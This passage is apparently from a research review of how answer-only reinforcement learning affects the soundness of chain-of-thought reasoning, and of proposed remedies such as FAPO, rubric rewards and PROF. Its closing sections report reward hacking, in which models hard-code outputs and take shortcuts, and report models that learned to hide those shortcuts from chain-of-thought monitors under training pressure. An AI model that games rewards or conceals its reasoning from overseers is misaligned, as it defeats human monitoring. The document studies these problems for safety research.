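$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

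JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A CIR near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer at the start of the chain as at the end.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the chain is clear enough to follow. The researchers remove any statement of the answer from the chain, then give the chain to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

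They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. Tasks that started with high scores tended to end with high scores, so training often preserved the model's earlier behavior. Gains in accuracy correlated significantly with gains in SR (0.57) but not with gains in CIR (0.17). Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

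On some tasks, the model didn't need a chain. Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these copies did about 5 percentage points better on average than the ones trained to reason. On tasks where either measure ended high, the copies trained to reason did 18 points better.

On one task, which involves a series of operations on a grid of numbers, the model's accuracy improved, but its chains became vague plans that didn't show the grid after each operation. On a geometry task, it learned to write out the slopes and line equations it needed, and both scores rose.

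Neither SR nor CIR measures whether a chain is sound. The flawed face-mask solution in Uesato and colleagues' study might well score 1 for SR, because a reader could get 12 from it without seeing the question. A valid solution that refers to "the given grid" without copying it out could score 0. A low CIR means the model didn't need its chain, which can be true even if every step is correct.

These results are therefore compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that more chains passed a judge. The tasks also differed, since a model can learn some ReasoningGym tasks without writing anything down, while competition problems usually require written working. If the answer doesn't depend on the chain, sound and flawed chains reach the correct answer equally often, so α equals β and the theorem gives no reason to expect the chain to improve.

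Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of answer-only training. They inserted arithmetic errors into its solutions to GSM8K problems and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. The model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the errors were no easier to detect at later checkpoints. The researchers conclude that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors.

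This test is limited because the model had only 1 billion parameters and its accuracy barely improved. The first checkpoint was at step 200, so the test would have missed any earlier change, and Wen and colleagues saw improvements within 20 steps in their run. A model could also make fewer errors without representing them differently.

### Did flawed chains cause R1-Zero's mixed languages?

Wen and colleagues suspect that R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read because its training reinforced flawed chains, since even its base model, DeepSeek-V3, could not guarantee the ideal case of α near 1 and β near 0. They think this is why DeepSeek had to train the later R1 model on example solutions before reinforcement learning.

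*DeepSeek-R1* explains the language mixing more simply, as a result of the base model's training on text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. Mixing was particularly common when the training prompts were in more than one language.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Chinese sentence from a chain in which the model writes that the division becomes "undefined" when x = 0, using English only for that word. The statement is true in either language, so the switch is not a reasoning error. The English word also takes one token instead of two and is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives.

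GRPO may even have reinforced language mixing because mixing helped the model reach correct answers. Li and colleagues found that mixing increased across checkpoints from another model's training. Within each group, responses that mixed languages were right more often than those in a single language, so they received higher advantages. This doesn't prove that mixing caused the success, so the researchers also tested QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese versions of MATH-500 problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points when it could write only in Chinese.

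Mixing languages doesn't always help. On questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the same model did better when restricted to Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that it reasoned better in Chinese on those questions but still tended to switch to English.

For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. The result fits the idea that mixing languages was useful, but doesn't rule out Wen and colleagues' explanation. If mixed-language chains had used flawed shortcuts to reach right answers, discouraging those chains could also have lowered accuracy. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to judge whether R1-Zero's mixed-language chains contained more reasoning errors than its single-language chains on the same questions.

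It is unclear how much R1-Zero mixed languages. In Li and colleagues' test on Chinese prompts, R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of problems and R1 in 27.1%, although DeepSeek had presented R1 as the remedy for language mixing. Li and colleagues note that they always took the model's most probable next token, which may explain the discrepancy.

Poor readability also has a simpler explanation, which is that an answer-only reward does not reward clear writing. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a model trained on GSM8K with GRPO alone still wrote badly formatted chains after 40,000 steps. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on 50 examples that taught only the form of a solution, and applied GRPO afterward. After 5,000 steps, its chains were clearly structured but still contained faulty logic.

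*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a more extreme case. During DAPO training, one model's reasoning became incoherent, and then it stopped writing any reasoning but still earned the format reward. When training instead began from a model fine-tuned on examples of reasoning, the chains stayed coherent and accuracy reached about 71%.

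Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that the text before an answer can help a model without meaning anything to a reader. They criticize DeepSeek's effort to remove mixed languages as an attempt to make the text look like human thought. On this view, R1-Zero's mixed languages were a presentation problem. Even if we don't accept their wider argument, we can't use unreadable or bilingual text to estimate how often R1-Zero reasoned badly.

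## Remedies and what they cost

Developers can keep the answer-only reward and lower β by choosing questions on which flawed chains rarely reach the right answer, such as those with stronger distractors. They can raise the starting value of $p_c$ by fine-tuning the model on good chains before reinforcement learning. Or they can make the reward depend on the chain, as factuality rewards do for single sentences. Most recent proposals change the reward, so they need a judge that can tell sound chains from flawed ones.

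### Partial credit for flawed positives

FAPO, Ding and colleagues' method, gives a response +1 if its answer is right and a judge finds no error in the reasoning, 0 if the answer is right but the judge finds an error (a flawed positive), and −1 if the answer is wrong. GRPO then calculates advantages as usual, so a flawed positive can become more or less likely depending on the rewards of the other responses in its group. The table compares FAPO with an answer-only reward in two groups of eight.

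| Group | Reward | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | Answer-only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| | FAPO | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | Answer-only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| | FAPO | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

In the first group, FAPO's mean reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25, so a flawed positive, which scores 0, is above average. In the second, the mean is +0.25, so a flawed positive is below average. The standard deviation is 0.83 in both groups. FAPO therefore reinforces flawed positives when wrong answers outnumber sound responses, and discourages them once sound responses are more common.

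On a scale from 0 to 1, FAPO's three rewards are 1, ½ and 0. If the judge catches every flaw, a flawed chain receives β/2 on average instead of β. In the earlier example, where a shortcut succeeded 95% of the time and sound chains 90%, FAPO would cut the shortcut's average reward from 0.95 to 0.475, far below that of sound reasoning.

Unlike an answer-only reward, FAPO also provides a signal when every answer in a group is right. In a group of six sound responses and two flawed positives, each sound response gets an advantage of +0.58 and each flawed one gets −1.73. But FAPO changes nothing if a group contains no sound responses. One flawed positive among seven wrong answers gets +2.65 with or without FAPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction in its reward.

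### A judge fast enough for training

The judge has to read responses with correct answers throughout training, so a large model would be too slow. Ding and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which caught 97.9% of the flawed positives in their benchmark, but only 69.4% of its flags were correct. They trained it with reinforcement learning on about 85,000 solutions in which Qwen3-32B had marked the first error.

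A judge that only has to answer yes or no can guess correctly without finding the error, so judges can produce flawed positives too. To discourage guessing, Ding and colleagues deducted more points the further the judge placed the error from its marked location. The trained judge caught 91.4% of flawed positives, and 87.5% of its flags were correct, which made it slightly better overall than Qwen3-32B. Using it increased training time by less than 20%.

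They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with and without the penalty. The flawed shares in the table are Qwen3-32B's verdicts on right answers.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, answer-only | 38.9% | 29.5% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, FAPO | 42.4% | 33.5% | 53.1% |
| Flawed share, answer-only | 15.5% | 10.9% | 45.7% |
| Flawed share, FAPO | 7.1% | 1.7% | 42.0% |

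FAPO improved accuracy on all three benchmarks but hardly changed the share of flawed reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Guessing is easier there, and the model had trained only on mathematics.

Qwen3-32B also supplied the labels for training the judge, so any kind of error it tends to miss could go both unpenalized and unmeasured. The researchers therefore read 20 correct answers from each model on each benchmark themselves. They found flaws in 15 of 60 from the answer-only model and 9 of 60 from the FAPO model. This difference is in the same direction as the one in the table, but it could be due to chance.

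### Are flawed positives useful early in training?

Ding and colleagues chose partial credit because they think flawed positives help at first and do harm later. Early on, the model writes few sound solutions, so giving flawed positives credit at least rewards the model for reaching right answers. Once it can write sound solutions, rewarding flawed ones equally perpetuates the flawed reasoning.

In a preliminary run, flawed positives received the same −1 reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first than with an answer-only reward, but ended clearly higher. The slow start supports the idea that flawed positives are useful early in training.

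Their comparison of penalties on a 7-billion-parameter model suggests that this benefit is small:

| Reward for a flawed positive | FAPO discourages flawed positives when | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (answer-only) | never | 32.1 |
| +1/3 | sound responses are more than twice as common as wrong ones | 34.6 |
| 0 (the default) | sound responses outnumber wrong ones | 36.8 |
| −1/3 | sound responses are more than half as common as wrong ones | 39.6 |

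The paper lists 1/3 and −1/3 as penalties, but they match its formula only if they are rewards. The harshest setting tested worked best, so the right amount of credit for a flawed positive may be lower than FAPO's default.

### Scoring solutions against a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a score for the whole solution. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, targeting the six types of flaw the researchers had found. A rubric might require the solver to rule out x = 0 before dividing by x, or to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases, but any valid method can earn full marks.

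The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score each response from 0 to 10 against the rubrics. They used this score as the reward for training Qwen3-4B-Base, with PPO instead of GRPO, and compared the result with the answer-only model described earlier.

On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The share with at least one correct final answer rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. Much of the verified gain therefore came with a gain in correct answers, and the gap between the two measures narrowed by 9.9 points.

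The kinds of flaw behind right answers also changed:

| Type of flaw | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Miracle Steps fell by 71%, but errors that didn't affect the answer became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer derivations, which have more opportunities for small slips. The change is worthwhile for most purposes, since a slip in a complete derivation does less damage than a missing derivation.

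Longer solutions could also be padding. Mang and colleagues argue against this because longer responses were less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). But harder problems tend to produce both longer solutions and more mistakes, so we would expect a negative correlation even if the model was padding.

Of the responses that the rubric scorer gave 10 out of 10, 17.6% were still flawed, compared with 98.2% of those it gave 0. The scorer was still better at finding flawed positives than a similar-sized model given only a list of flaw types, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.55.

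Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from that of a strong teacher. A fair comparison would require Gemini to score solutions without rubrics, which they estimate would take about 200 calls per problem instead of one. They also dropped problems where Gemini's answer disagreed with the answer key, so the method depends on a teacher that can already solve the training problems.

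Another limitation is that the scorer stays fixed during training. As the model improves, it may find valid methods that are new to the scorer and receive low scores. The model also has time to learn which flaws a fixed scorer misses. Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the final results, although comparisons with human annotators found no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

### Filtering instead of adding scores

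A simpler idea is to score each step with a process reward model and add the average score to the answer reward. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this under the name Blend. The model learned to write long, repetitive solutions whose extra steps raised the average, and its accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO.

Ding and colleagues found the opposite problem when they rewarded the share of steps before the first error. Their model wrote only the steps it was confident about. Accuracy improved early and then stalled, and the solutions had more unexplained jumps.

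Ye and colleagues' alternative, PROF, uses step scores only to decide which responses to train on:

1. Sample more responses than the update needs, and check their answers.
2. Average the step scores within each response. Penalize right-answer responses that have only one step or too many, so that padding doesn't help.
3. Rank the right and wrong responses separately.
4. Keep the right responses with the highest step scores. Among the wrong ones, either keep those with the lowest scores (PROF-BOTH) or choose at random (PROF-POS). Keep the numbers of right and wrong responses as equal as possible.
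5. Run GRPO on the remaining responses with the ordinary answer-only reward.

In the group of eight from the beginning, responses 1 and 2 were sound, response 3 was a flawed positive, and response 4 was wrong because of a slip in the last line. If PROF-BOTH keeps four responses and the step scores are accurate, it will keep responses 1 and 2 and two of the thoroughly bad ones. The sound responses then get +1 each and the bad ones get −1 each. Response 3 no longer gets its undeserved credit of +1.29, and response 4 no longer gets its penalty of −0.77.

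Filtering is harder to exploit than Blend because a high step score can't earn a response more than the usual credit for a right answer. But PROF only ignores the flawed positives it catches, while FAPO can make them less likely. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Blend | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
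| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

PROF-BOTH did worse than GRPO on the Llama model. Ye and colleagues used a process reward model trained on text from Qwen models, and suggest that selecting randomly among wrong responses is safer when step scores are less reliable.

Ye and colleagues also compared the reasoning on problems that both the GRPO and PROF versions of the 7B model answered correctly. They generated eight completions from each step of the two solutions and counted how many reached the right answer. PROF's success rate was higher on all five benchmarks, by 9.2% to 37.4%, a much larger gap than in accuracy. This test shows that PROF's steps were more useful for reaching the answer, but not that they were valid.

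In a more direct check, Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the correct answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave before training. Discarding the half of the correct answers that PROF scored lower removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. This reduced the flawed share only from about 26% to 18%. On test questions after training, Claude found flawed reasoning in 8% of the GRPO model's correct answers and 6% of the PROF model's.

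PROF's main drawback is that it generates and scores responses it then discards, though it saves some computation by updating the model on fewer responses. When compared using the same estimated amount of computation, PROF still improved accuracy more than GRPO did, especially on the hardest problems.

### Fine-tuning on good chains first

None of these rewards can reinforce a sound method that the model never tries. A developer can introduce the method by fine-tuning the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning raises $p_c$ at the start of reinforcement learning but in principle leaves β and the reward unchanged.

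Even a modest head start for the sound method could matter. In an earlier example, 15% of the model's chains initially used sound reasoning and 25% used a shortcut. Both always succeeded, and the shortcut took over under Rad and colleagues' equations. If fine-tuning changed the starting shares to 30% sound and 20% shortcut, the same equations would favour the sound method. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of sound to shortcut chains would stay at three to two.

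Yu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on eight ReasoningGym tasks where answer-only training had left the reasoning chains almost unused and uninformative. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write chains as if teaching a student, fine-tuned a model on those chains without the final answers, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives the approximate final scores for causal importance (whether the model uses its chain) and sufficiency (whether another model can follow it).

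| Example chains | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Final accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. On a task that applies a series of operations to a grid, the model originally wrote vague plans. After fine-tuning on 64 examples and further training, it wrote out the grid after each operation.

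Writing this few good examples is usually inexpensive, but it takes a person or a stronger model. Neither test score measures whether the reasoning steps are valid. An answer-only reward can also bring back a shortcut if it succeeds more often than the sound method.

### Rewarding chains that are used and sufficient

Yu and colleagues also added the two scores to the reward directly, one at a time:

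$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + w \times \text{score}$$

A weight $w$ of 1 worked best. Both scores improved, even though each run rewarded only one of them, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer-only reward. This method needs no example chains. To reduce computation, the researchers measured causal importance at ten points in each chain instead of after every token.

Rewarding causal importance could make an answer-only reward work better, because sound reasoning can receive a higher reward than flawed reasoning only if the answer depends on the chain of thought.

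A model could exploit the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its chain, which would make the chain understandable by itself. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter score that first removes paraphrases of the question. That score improved too, so copying can't explain the whole gain.

A clear but invalid argument can still earn full marks under either reward. The rewards also add no information about how to solve the task, and they did not reliably raise accuracy when the model's initial accuracy was near zero.

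### Proofs that a program can check

For mathematics, a developer can ask for a formal proof instead of relying on a language-model judge. The proof can be written in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The reward can still be 1 or 0, so GRPO needs no changes. If the reward program also rejects placeholders and unauthorized assumptions, an invalid proof can't earn a reward, and β for the submitted proof is effectively zero.

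Checking proofs in Lean requires someone to translate each problem into formal language. If the translation is wrong, the model can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Many questions can't be translated usefully. For example, Lean can check what follows from the premise that newborns need vitamin K to make platelets, but it can't show that the premise is false.

Lean also doesn't check the informal reasoning that comes before the proof. A model asked to prove that n² + n is always even might reason, falsely, that n² is always even, and then write a formal proof that cites a library theorem about n(n + 1). Lean would accept the proof, and GRPO would reinforce the false reasoning too. The formal proof plays the same role here as a final answer, so the Logic Prior matters as much as before. The assumption may be safer than with numerical answers, since a valid proof is much harder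 to reach by luck.

### Learning to write chains that look sound

The main objection to scoring chains is that the model may learn to satisfy the judge without reasoning any better. Researchers who read chains to detect misbehavior share this concern. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, used one language model to check another's reasoning for reward hacking in programming tasks. The monitor could be far more effective than one given only actions and outputs. Adding its verdicts to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved models, as long as the optimization was light.

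The models learned to hide their intentions under stronger optimization. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues from this result that developers should train only on the final output and never on the signals they use to detect misbehaviour, because training on those signals teaches the model to defeat them.

Google later reported an accidental example, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

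The model wasn't taking fewer shortcuts either, since signs of them in its solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same percentage, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from 89 to 80.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses similar accidents at another company. It warns that a later model fine-tuned on the affected chains could partly inherit the concealment. Developers who fine-tune on good chains therefore need to know how the source model was trained.

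### Penalizing false steps and penalizing admissions

Google's accidental penalty differs from FAPO's in what it discouraged. A model that writes "I will hard-code the expected output" describes its plan accurately. If the penalty targets that sentence while the shortcut still earns the task reward, the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to drop the sentence and keep the shortcut, which leaves less information in the chain of thought about what the model did.

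FAPO and rubric rewards penalize steps that are themselves wrong. If the model replaces a false step with a valid one, the chain improves, because soundness depends only on what the chain contains. Deleting the step may leave a gap, which a good judge should also notice. A perfect judge would accept only sound chains.

Judges miss some flawed reasoning. FAPO's judge, for example, missed 8.6% of the flawed positives in its benchmark. Random misses do limited harm, but if the misses share a recognizable pattern, the model may learn to produce it, as Egashira and colleagues' models learned to exploit a faulty checker. One precaution is to measure progress with a separate judge that is used neither to compute the reward nor to train the judge that does.

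Even a perfect judge of whether a chain of reasoning is sound can't tell whether the model used it to reach the answer. If the model that derived x = −827 and then wrote the correct answer, 73, had memorized 73, a rubric reward might teach it to write a valid derivation around the remembered answer. That would help someone who needs a correct derivation, but it would remove a useful warning sign for anyone who wants to know where the answer came from.

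The 71% fall in Miracle Steps could therefore reflect less reliance on memory, better derivations around remembered answers, or both. Mang and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these explanations, but cutting the chains short and asking the trained model for its answer, as Yu and colleagues did, would help.

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward doesn't fully prevent concealment. In toy experiments from *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a model penalized for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, which was never penalized.
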